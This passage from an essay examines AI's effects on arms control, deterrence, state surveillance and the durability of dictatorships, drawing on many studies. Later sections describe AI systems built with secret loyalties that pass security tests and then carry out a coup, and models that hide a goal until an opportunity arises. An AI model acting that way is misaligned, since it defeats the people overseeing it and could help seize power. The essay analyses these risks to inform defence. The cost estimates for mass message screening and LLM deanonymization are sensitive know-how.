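Some cooperation needs no inspection. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if both sides had them. Similarly, no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share methods that would prevent this. However, a method that makes AI obey its owners may also make it a better weapon, so governments might hold back the most useful research.

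### Deterrence by sabotage

If inspections are impossible, states might restrain each other with threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system they called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would sabotage the project, by covert means or cyberattack if possible and by bombing its data centres as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would start such a project.

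For the threat of sabotage to work, each side would have to be able to detect a dangerous project early enough and damage it badly. Both would also have to roughly agree on which projects were dangerous, or one would provoke sabotage without realizing it. The target would have to believe the threat beforehand and, if sabotage happened anyway, accept the loss without starting a war.

Nuclear deterrence is easier because a state threatens to respond to an attack that everyone would notice. With AI, it would have to act before any attack, based on intelligence about what was happening inside a building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government might bomb the wrong data centre after a rival had begun to hide its work. They also note that cyberattacks have seldom done severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wars between countries skilled at them. AI could make data centres harder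 to hack, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat.

The Lowy Institute article goes further, arguing that deterrence can't work if the first to deploy AGI gains an enormous advantage, because each side would rush to launch an unfinished system before the other could stop it. This objection depends on the assumption of a decisive advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have reasons to doubt. Without that advantage, though, a government would also have less reason to risk a war by sabotaging its rival.

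At best, sabotage would delay superintelligence. Better chips and training methods would keep making it easier to build, so countries would have to keep threatening sabotage indefinitely or reach an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum couldn't determine whether deterrence or racing is more likely to lead to nuclear war. They mention severe economic sanctions as another way to punish cheating. Sanctions are slower than sabotage but much less likely to start a war.

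### Two precedents

The missile treaty that Fujimoto and Benz describe, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, is among the clearest successes in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Inspectors watched the destruction, made visits at short notice and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. Because the ban was total, finding a single missile would have proved a violation.

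The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned a whole class of weapons, but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Many who worked in the programme apparently believed the Americans were cheating too.

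The same two powers signed both treaties, so hostility alone can't explain the different results. Inspections mattered, and missiles are easier to inspect than biological weapons. A missile is large and has no civilian use, whereas a laboratory that grows bacteria for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon. The missile treaty also removed weapons that frightened both sides, since some could reach their targets within about ten minutes.

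Even this success did not last. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Military AI has more in common with biological weapons than with missiles because the same model can serve a hospital or an army, and nobody can tell which from outside. The Shenzhen promise has the same weakness as the 1972 convention, since each government must take the other's word. A limit on large data centres or long-range armed drones would be closer to the missile treaty, but inspectors would need access to some of each country's most secret sites. The Soviet Union refused that kind of access for decades, until the late 1980s.

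## What AI adds to state surveillance, and which limits work

A government can build a surveillance system without any rival to provoke it, and no treaty partner will ask to inspect it. Until recently, the main limit on governments was labour. Collecting data already took little of it, because phone companies log every call, cameras run unattended and a tap on a cable copies whatever passes through. But people had to review what was collected. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time in 1989, in a country of about 16 million, and still did not hear most conversations.

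### From collecting to understanding

Ordinary software automated some of this work long before modern AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. But a system like this needs tidy records and finds only people the police have already listed.

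AI can analyse material that isn't neatly organised. Facial recognition turns video into a record of who was where, and speech recognition turns phone calls into text. A language model can then search the text for people who are angry with the government or arranging to meet, even if they avoid obvious keywords. It can also match records that spell one person's name differently, and summarise a thousand-page file in one page. Police used to need a suspect to justify the hours this work took, but with these tools they can search a whole city for people who seem to be organising something.

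AI can also identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on their posts. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 percent), got 25 wrong and declined to name nearly all the rest. Each attempt took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours, and cost $1 to $4. At that price, a state could try to name 100,000 anonymous critics for at most $400,000.

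It would succeed less often with people who were trying to hide. As Lermen and colleagues point out, someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn may not care much about anonymity. In a harder test, they used a related method to match people's accounts across different film forums on Reddit. When they required 99 percent of its matches to be correct, it found only 2.8 percent of the true matches. A secret police force might accept more false matches in order to find more of the true ones.

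### The cost of reading everyone's messages

The model in the Hacker News test used the same clues that a skilled investigator would. The main change is the lower price. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives an idea of the difference by comparing people and a language model at labelling TikTok comments as hateful or not. Workers recruited online labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or about 8 cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

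Newer models are cheaper still. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model for high-volume work, by about 80 percent in July 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It now costs $0.20 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $1.20 per million that it writes. If each message and its instructions take up 200 tokens and the model replies with a 10-token verdict, screening a million messages costs $52, of which $40 is for reading them and $12 is for writing the verdicts.

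| Reader | Cost of a million short messages |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | $83,000 |
| GPT-5.2, at the price in the TikTok study | $1,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at its list price | $52 |

In a country of 50 million people who each send 40 messages a day, the state could use Luna to read every message for about $38 million a year. Human readers would cost about $61 billion a year. If each message took them 20 seconds, the state would need 1.4 million people reading for eight hours every day.

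These prices are only a rough guide. Luna would cost several times more if it reasoned at length before each verdict. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how well people and models interpret the word "they", warns that what a company charges for a model is not its true cost, which includes hardware and energy. Crowdworkers in that study also cost about 41 cents per example, five times as much as the TikTok labellers, because people charge more for harder tasks. But even if Luna's true cost were ten times its price, it would be less than 1 percent of the cost of human readers, so money would no longer stop a government from reading everything it could obtain.

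### Protests and police purchases in China

The best statistical evidence on whether such tools suppress dissent comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news-based data on 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had barely risen beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

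It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police own. They identified the weather conditions that made unrest more likely, then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

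A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition reduced the effect of favorable weather on protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that identifying people mattered more than filming them. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks had no significant effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run cities. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs.

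The size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest version of the analysis, it is not statistically significant by the usual standard, though the result is firmer in the version with the most controls. The police also chose where to buy the technology, so an unmeasured difference between cities could explain the result. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

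### Arrests instead of welfare

Xu's study helps explain why a government would want to identify its opponents individually. A dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people can try to keep everyone content with public services, but this is expensive and doesn't win over the committed opponents. Once surveillance reveals who they are, arresting them is cheaper.

Xu compared Chinese counties that got parts of the Golden Shield surveillance project at different times. Security spending rose 4 to 12 percent more, depending on the method, in areas that had finished the first phase by 2005. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. These counties had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, a large difference given that the average across all counties was 0.13. Welfare spending grew more slowly in areas with more surveillance,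 so surveillance may also harm people the police never arrest.

By 2017 the difference in political prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had succeeded, or that dissidents had learned to hide, which would mean that it had begun to fail. Xu couldn't tell from the data which explanation was right. The cameras and databases in the study also mostly predate modern AI. The results show how one government used better information about its citizens, and AI would presumably give it more.

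### What people stop reading

Even without arrests, surveillance can lead people to avoid legal activities because someone might be watching, which researchers call a chilling effect. In 2016, the legal scholar Jon Penney looked for this effect in views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb". He compared the months before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the American government's mass surveillance of the internet.

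Penney excluded the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Views of the remaining articles fell suddenly by just under 25 percent. Monthly views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the drop, and shrank by about 26,000 a month after it.

The study had no true control group, because the surveillance could have affected anyone online. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) also notes that the data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move might explain the long decline, but it does not explain a sudden drop in one month well. An earlier study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5 percent. A chilling effect therefore seems likely, but its size and duration are much less clear.

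People may also get used to being watched. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue from Chinese evidence that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they learn the actual risk of disobeying. If so, a government that wanted to keep people cautious would have to continue punishing some of them, and AI would make it easier to choose whom.

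### Moscow's metro and American roads

Democracies use similar tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, each in a different country, including Russia and the United States. In both democracies and autocracies, they found police using data that other agencies had collected for administration, laws too weak to deter misuse, and human checks that users ignored. They chose systems with plenty of public documentation in English, so the comparison can't show how common these problems are.

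The Moscow metro has a facial recognition system called Sfera. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and concluded in 2023 that facial recognition had played an important part in arresting hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some of them on the metro before they could reach a protest. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro. Police traced him, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction, so the ruling was unlikely to change anything in Moscow.

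The American system belongs to Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras read licence plates and whose network lets police forces search each other's records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected to protests. It could do this because public-records laws let outsiders obtain the search logs. Several cities ended their contracts with Flock after news coverage of such searches. Moscow's residents have no comparable way to find out who searched for them or to get the cameras removed.

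### Mistakes, poor data and protests that happened anyway

Facial recognition still makes mistakes, but fewer than it used to. In 2019 researchers from the University of Essex observed trials by London's Metropolitan Police and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. In the year to September 2025, the same force scanned more than 3 million faces and counted 10 false alerts. The scans led to 962 arrests, some for violent or sexual offences. These are the force's own figures, but the benefit of those arrests is hard to dismiss, especially for the victims.

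A rate of 10 errors in 3 million would still mean 100 false alerts a day in a city that scanned 30 million faces daily. A longer list of wanted people would probably produce more false alerts, because each face would have more chances to resemble someone on it. The errors also don't affect everyone equally, since 8 of the 10 people the London system wrongly flagged were Black. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his licence photo to a blurry video. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial match alone.

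Finding a rare kind of person is harder because there are few examples to learn from. Leaked slides that The Intercept published in 2015 describe SKYNET, an American programme that searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for terrorist couriers. It had seven known couriers to learn from. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the best version wrongly flagged 0.008 percent of everyone else, or about 4,400 people. It gave one of its highest scores to Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job included travelling to interview militants.

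The same problem would affect a government that used a language model to read 2 billion messages a day. If the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would produce 20 million false alarms daily, and checking them at 20 seconds each would take about 14,000 full-time workers. A second, more capable model could do some of the checking. But a democracy has to worry about every innocent person it investigates, while a dictatorship may not mind frightening a few thousand of them.

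Even a well-equipped dictatorship can't prevent every protest. In November 2022, after a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID-19 lockdowns, often holding blank sheets of paper. Within two weeks the government had abandoned most of its restrictions. Police later used phone data and cameras to trace some of the protesters and detained a number of them. Surveillance thus made taking part riskier and may have discouraged later protests. This is compatible with Beraja and colleagues' estimate that AI weakened a cause of unrest without removing it.

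### Europe's bans

The European Union's AI Act contains some of the world's most explicit bans on AI surveillance, and they took effect in February 2025. It bars companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or security cameras. It also bars police from predicting that someone will commit a crime based on a personality profile alone, and from using live facial recognition in public places.

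The ban on live recognition has exceptions for finding missing people and certain victims, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The London system, which scans passers-by for thousands of wanted people at once, would be hard to justify under these rules.

A government can easily get round the ban in two ways. The act doesn't apply to national security, and governments have a lot of freedom to decide what that includes. Police can also record a crowd and run the search later, which the act allows under looser conditions. Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

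Hungary tested the ban in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law that allowed the Budapest Pride march to be prohibited and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The offence carried a fine of about €500. Many lawyers said this broke the AI Act, because the offence was far too minor for any exception. The government could reply that its police matched still images after the event, so the search wasn't live. The Commission said it was studying the law but took no action before the march. More than 100,000 people came anyway, and the police later announced they would not fine them.

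The act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies. Companies outside Europe are also hard to punish. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under an older data protection law. The American company had scraped billions of photos to build a face search engine for police. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

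### American law on bought data and foreign intelligence

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. But the ruling didn't stop agencies from buying similar records. Apps collect people's locations and sell them to data brokers, who resell them to anyone who pays, including the police, immigration authorities and the armed forces. The records usually don't include names, but leaving names out offers little protection. Lermen and colleagues cite research showing that four points of time and place are enough to single out 95 percent of people in a set of phone records.

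Current rules on data sales protect Americans more from foreign governments than from their own. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require government agencies to get a court order before buying personal data from brokers, but the Senate never voted on the bill. A Justice Department rule has restricted sales of bulk data to China, Russia and four other countries since April 2025, but leaves American agencies free to buy. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against several brokers, but when it stopped one of them, Gravy Analytics, from selling sensitive location data, it made an exception for national security and law enforcement.

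A separate law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, with help from companies such as Google. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the targets, who numbered about 290,000 in 2024. The law gives foreigners almost no protection. It gives some to Americans who write to a target, but the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name, usually without a warrant.

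The court has caught serious abuses. One of its opinions, released in 2023, showed that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times over several years, including to search for people arrested at racial justice protests. Oversight evidently made a difference, because after the bureau tightened its procedures, its searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, by the intelligence agencies' own count. However, in 2024 the House rejected a general requirement for warrants in a 212–212 tie, and agencies can avoid the court by collecting data overseas under a presidential order.

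The number of searches would also be a less useful measure of surveillance if AI did the searching. The rules are designed for officials who type in names, and agencies count these searches. A model that summarised the whole database could report on thousands of Americans without anyone entering their names, and it is unclear how the agencies would count that.

### Export controls

Democracies can also try to keep surveillance tools away from repressive governments. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to eight Chinese technology companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, over their role in the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to these companies, and officials usually refuse to grant one.

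The controls came late. The Golden Shield had long been running on networking hardware from the American company Cisco, according to two lawsuits that Xu mentions. By 2019 China had its own surveillance industry, which kept growing despite the controls. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 92 billion in 2024.

Repression helped to build this industry. Beraja and colleagues found that a Chinese facial recognition company produced about 49 percent more software within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, and became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that can't buy from America or Europe can buy from China instead, or smuggle the equipment in. Reuters found that Moscow's facial recognition depended on chips from Nvidia and Intel, and that such chips kept reaching Russia through other countries after the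 2022 sanctions. Export controls probably raise the price of surveillance and delay the best equipment, but they seldom prevent a purchase.

### AI companies' rules

OpenAI and other leading developers forbid customers from using their models for unlawful or repressive surveillance, and sometimes enforce the rule. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts it had traced to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool that searched social media for human rights protests and was meant to report them to the Chinese authorities.

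OpenAI found the accounts because it could see what their users typed. It believed that the tool ran on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and someone who runs a model on their own computers has no account that a company could close. The best downloadable models are less capable than the best commercial ones, but sorting messages doesn't require the best. In the TikTok study, the researchers ran a downloadable model, Qwen3.5, on their own chips.

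The safeguards inside the models are also patchy. In the spring of 2026, Hussain sent ChatGPT 55 plain requests for help with surveillance and got substantive guidance for 33 of them. The requests were not a representative sample and included ordinary technical tasks, such as setting up facial recognition across several cameras. A shop might need the same code as a secret police force, so refusing every such request would also block many legitimate customers.

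A company has even less power over its own government, which can offer large contracts or threaten to withhold them, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance showed. The company's managers can also change its rules at any time. Those rules are therefore most useful against small groups and foreign agencies that want the convenience of a commercial model.

### Encryption

End-to-end encryption is the limit that depends least on a government's good faith. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp scramble each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can read it. A state that taps the cable gets text that no language model can read, so the cheap analysis in the earlier calculation becomes impossible. To read the messages, the state has to get into one of the phones, with spyware or by seizing it. Hacking phones one at a time is expensive and risks discovery,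 which brings back the old constraint on surveillance.

Encryption doesn't hide faces in the street, public posts or purchases. Phone companies can still see where a phone is, and WhatsApp can see who writes to whom and when. An AI assistant that reads messages on a phone to summarise them could also expose them if it sent the text to a company's servers.

Governments also use the law against encryption. Early in 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest protection from British customers. Russia blocked Signal in 2024, and since September 2025 it has required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app without end-to-end encryption. Some Russians still reach Signal through software that disguises their connection. But most people use whichever app their friends and employers use, so a government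 that can move enough of the population to an app it controls can read most messages without breaking encryption.

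## Whether surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent

A government that can identify every protester may still fall. The case for ranking surveillance above war and lost skills therefore depends mostly on whether AI could keep a dictatorship in power for good. People who fear this reason as follows:

1. Dictatorships have ended because people inside the country resisted, because they lost a war, or because the leader died.
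2. AI could block all three exits.
3. A regime protected in this way could survive indefinitely, and might spread across the world.
4. The loss would then be comparable to human extinction.

Most writers on the subject worry about totalitarianism, in which the state demands complete obedience in every part of life. Ordinary autocracy is much more common. Nearly half the world's people live under non-democratic rule, according to Egorov and Sonin (2024), but few of those governments try to control everything.

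### How long autocracies last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) tracks 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by its rules, written or unwritten, about who can lead and who influences decisions, so one regime can have several leaders. The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was 8 years for both military governments and personal dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments. Monarchies and regimes run by a dominant party typically lasted around 23 years.

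Totalitarian regimes have varied just as much in how long they last. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for 12, but Soviet communism lasted 74 years and the Kim family has held North Korea since 1948.

In the data, more than half of the autocracies that broke down were replaced by another autocracy. Fewer than one in five of those that fell to force, such as a coup, uprising or invasion, gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or insiders changing the rules.

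The first premise leaves out these peaceful endings, which AI might also make rarer. A ruler who can easily crush the opposition has less reason to bargain with it. Personal dictators already have strong reasons to hold on to power, since 69 percent of them went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after losing office.

Removing one cause of collapse would not make a regime permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 4 percent chance of falling each year: 2 points from resistance at home, 1 from war and 1 from a struggle over the succession. It has an even chance of lasting 17 years. If AI ended all resistance, it would have an even chance of lasting 34 years, and if AI also prevented succession struggles, 69. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the total risk would have to fall to about 0.07 percent a year. Monarchies had the lowest rate in the data, at about 2 percent, nearly thirty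 times that.

This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but a regime that has survived for a century may be less likely to fall than a new one. The Ottoman dynasty ruled for about 600 years, though it too lost the throne after defeat in a war.

### Resistance at home

Surveillance helps a dictator most by making it harder for opponents to find each other, which they must do before they can act. If twelve officers are planning a coup and each has a 5 percent chance of giving it away, they have a 54 percent chance of keeping it secret. If AI monitoring raises each officer's chance of exposure to 30 percent, that falls to about 1 percent. A moderate improvement in detection can therefore stop almost every large conspiracy. Surveillance may have a similar effect on crowds, since there is evidence from China that facial recognition makes protests less likely, though the measured effect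 was much smaller.

Detection is only useful to a dictatorship if someone will act on it. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The Stasi knew about the march, and armed police and soldiers were ready to stop it, but the authorities backed down. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The newsletter issue *A new book, “How Tyrants Fall,” explains what keeps strongmen awake* describes how two dictators fell in 2024 after losing their enforcers. In Bangladesh the army refused to keep violently suppressing student protests, and in Syria the security forces dissolved as rebels advanced.

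AI might remove this weakness by replacing the people who can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running. If machines did all this work and obeyed one person, nobody could refuse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that strikes would lose their force too, because people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

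The same machines could also help someone take power. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen, even in an established democracy. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey him instead of the law. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, which pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into an army's robots. Plotters might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of it.

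The mechanism is convincing, but it requires robots that can replace soldiers in tasks such as patrolling a city and making arrests. Davidson and colleagues wrote that they had in mind AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Software has advanced quickly since then, but no army is known to have machines that could police a capital without human help. Secret loyalties are closer to being possible, because researchers have already built small demonstration models that behave normally until there is an opportunity to pursue a hidden goal.

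### Defeat in war

Foreign armies brought down the Nazis, Mussolini, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. A dictator with much better AI than his enemies might be safe from such a defeat, because the AI could run his weapons, find theirs and speed up his military research. But a nuclear arsenal already provides much of this protection, as it does for North Korea. Foreign conquest was unlikely to end the dictatorships that matter most in this argument even before modern AI.

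Rivals can also weaken a dictatorship without fighting it, by growing richer or showing its people a better way to live. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this kind of pressure is a large part of why totalitarian regimes have not lasted. In an extract on Econlib (2005) from a chapter he was writing, he describes a "totalitarian dilemma". A regime lasts only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the last. But it also has to keep up with freer countries, which means letting future leaders learn from them, and what they learn may weaken their commitment.

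### The death of the leader

Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he had, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan uses both cases to argue that succession is the main obstacle to lasting totalitarianism. But the Soviet Communist Party held power for 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese Communist Party is still in power.

Regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) summarises research by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor on all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases the regime was still in place through the following year, compared with 43 percent when the leader left in some other way. The difference is probably due partly to the kind of leader who dies in office. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor wrote in Good Authority that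 such leaders had ruled for 16 years on average, against seven for the others, so many of them had already built a strong regime.

The most extreme dictatorships may be more fragile than others. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands, as an AI-enabled dictator would have done.

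80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that such a dictator could leave an AI system in control of the army, the police cameras and the computer networks, to go on pursuing his goals after his death. Software doesn't age, and engineers could protect it from gradual change by storing many copies and correcting any errors.

Perfect copying would keep the instructions the same, but it wouldn't settle what they meant in a situation the dictator had never imagined. If officials could reinterpret or update the system, they would become the new rulers and might soften the regime, as Deng did. If nobody could, an AI would be governing the country without human control. That regime would be permanent only if the system never made a serious mistake, and it is hard to see how its designers could test that in advance.

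### One country or the whole world

A lasting national dictatorship is much easier to imagine than a worldwide one. North Korea's has lasted 78 years and survived two successions with little advanced technology. A dictatorship in a larger country with good AI could presumably last longer, and it could buy or steal the tools if it couldn't invent them. Davidson and colleagues note that outsiders could still intervene against a dictator who controlled only one state, unless they had signed lasting treaties not to interfere.

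To rule the world, a dictator would also have to overcome every other government, including those with nuclear weapons. No empire has come close to ruling the world. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's people at its peak. In the mid-1980s about a third lived under communist governments, but those governments had split into rival camps, and China and the Soviet Union had fought on their border in 1969. Today no country produces more than about a quarter of the world's economic output.

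A dictatorship could come to control the whole world in two main ways. In the first, one country gets so far ahead in AI that it can stop others from developing their own, or grows richer than all of them combined. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid AI progress could produce such a lead, in which case a coup in that country could become a takeover of the world. In the second, governments might peacefully create a strong world authority to deal with shared dangers, and a would-be dictator might then capture it.

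The fourth premise is much more plausible for a world dictatorship than for a national one. Permanent tyranny over 1.4 billion people would be terrible, but more than four-fifths of humanity would still be free to shape its own future. Unless the dictatorship later came to dominate everyone else, the loss would be smaller than the 50 or 90 percent of expected value that Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe.

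Even a world dictatorship might not be as bad as extinction, though 80,000 Hours says its victims could face a fate just as bad or worse. The abstract of Caplan's finished chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, argues that the totalitarian governments of the last century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with no such ambition and nothing to fear might let people live comfortably, though without any say in how they were governed. But nobody could force him to, and he might still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism.

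### How likely is it?

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. On Econlib (2008), he acknowledged the "complexity and guesswork" behind the number. He also gave estimates for particular circumstances.

| If this happens in the next thousand years | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 5% |
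| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, but with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country is left | 25% |

The number of countries makes by far the largest difference, a factor of 250 between the last two rows. If these were the only two possibilities, his overall 5 percent would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world government. Surveillance isn't one of his conditions. The estimates also predate modern AI, which might make conquest and succession easier than he assumed.

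80,000 Hours puts the chance of a permanent dictatorship at about 0.3 percent by multiplying three guesses about roughly the next century: a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, also from 80,000 Hours, reports that the analyst who made this estimate puts the chance at "much less than 1%".

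The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's covers a period ten times as long. If the risk stayed at 0.3 percent every century, it would add up to about 3 percent over a thousand years. This similarity is only weak support for either number, since both are guesses and they describe slightly different outcomes. 80,000 Hours counts a single large country under permanent rule as a form of stable totalitarianism, whereas Caplan's estimate is only for a world government.

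The first of the three guesses now looks too low, given how quickly AI has improved. But raising it from 25 to 75 percent would still leave the overall risk just under 1 percent. The estimated 5 percent chance of success matters more, because it could be wrong by a much larger factor, and we can learn little from earlier regimes about armies that can't disobey. Davidson and colleagues give no overall probability. They think the danger is significant, but that countermeasures could make it very small if work on them starts now.

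### Fear produces bad data

Dictators often don't know what is happening in their own countries, because people are afraid to tell them. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, had one of the most feared secret police forces in Europe. But on 21 December 1989 he addressed a crowd in Bucharest that he expected to be loyal, and was visibly stunned when it began to jeer. He fled the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day.

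AI trained on what frightened people say could have the same problem. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". Using data on censorship in China, he found that an AI censor was less accurate the more censorship and repression had shaped its training data. It did even worse in a crisis, when people stopped hiding their opinions. Adding more of the same data didn't easily fix this. Data from freer societies helped, but there would be no freer societies under a world dictatorship.

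However, fear distorts what people say more than what they do. A system that tracks phones, purchases and journeys can detect that twelve officers have started meeting at night, even if all of them praise the leader in public. Organisers have to communicate and move around, so they can't hide as completely as someone who is merely unhappy.

Bad information also harms a country's people more reliably than its ruler. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors. The state relied on their figures and took too much grain, and tens of millions of people starved, but Mao's regime survived. A misinformed dictator is in more danger if he has foreign rivals who can exploit his mistakes. The information problem is therefore a good reason to expect an AI dictatorship to govern badly, but a weaker reason to expect it to fall.

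### Rivals, dissidents and disloyal machines

Repression can also weaken a country by driving out or silencing the people it needs. The historian Stephen Kotkin told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that tsarist Russia repressed the engineers and intellectuals it needed to compete as a great power. Caplan's dilemma is a version of this problem. As long as free countries remain, a dictatorship that stifles new ideas should fall behind.

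AI could weaken this pressure. If machines can do the engineering, a ruler no longer needs independent-minded people for it. He can also copy what freer countries invent. Falling behind may not matter much if he has nuclear weapons and doesn't mind his country being poor. Rivals are therefore a strong protection against a world dictatorship, which by definition can't exist until they are gone, but they help people under a national dictatorship much less.

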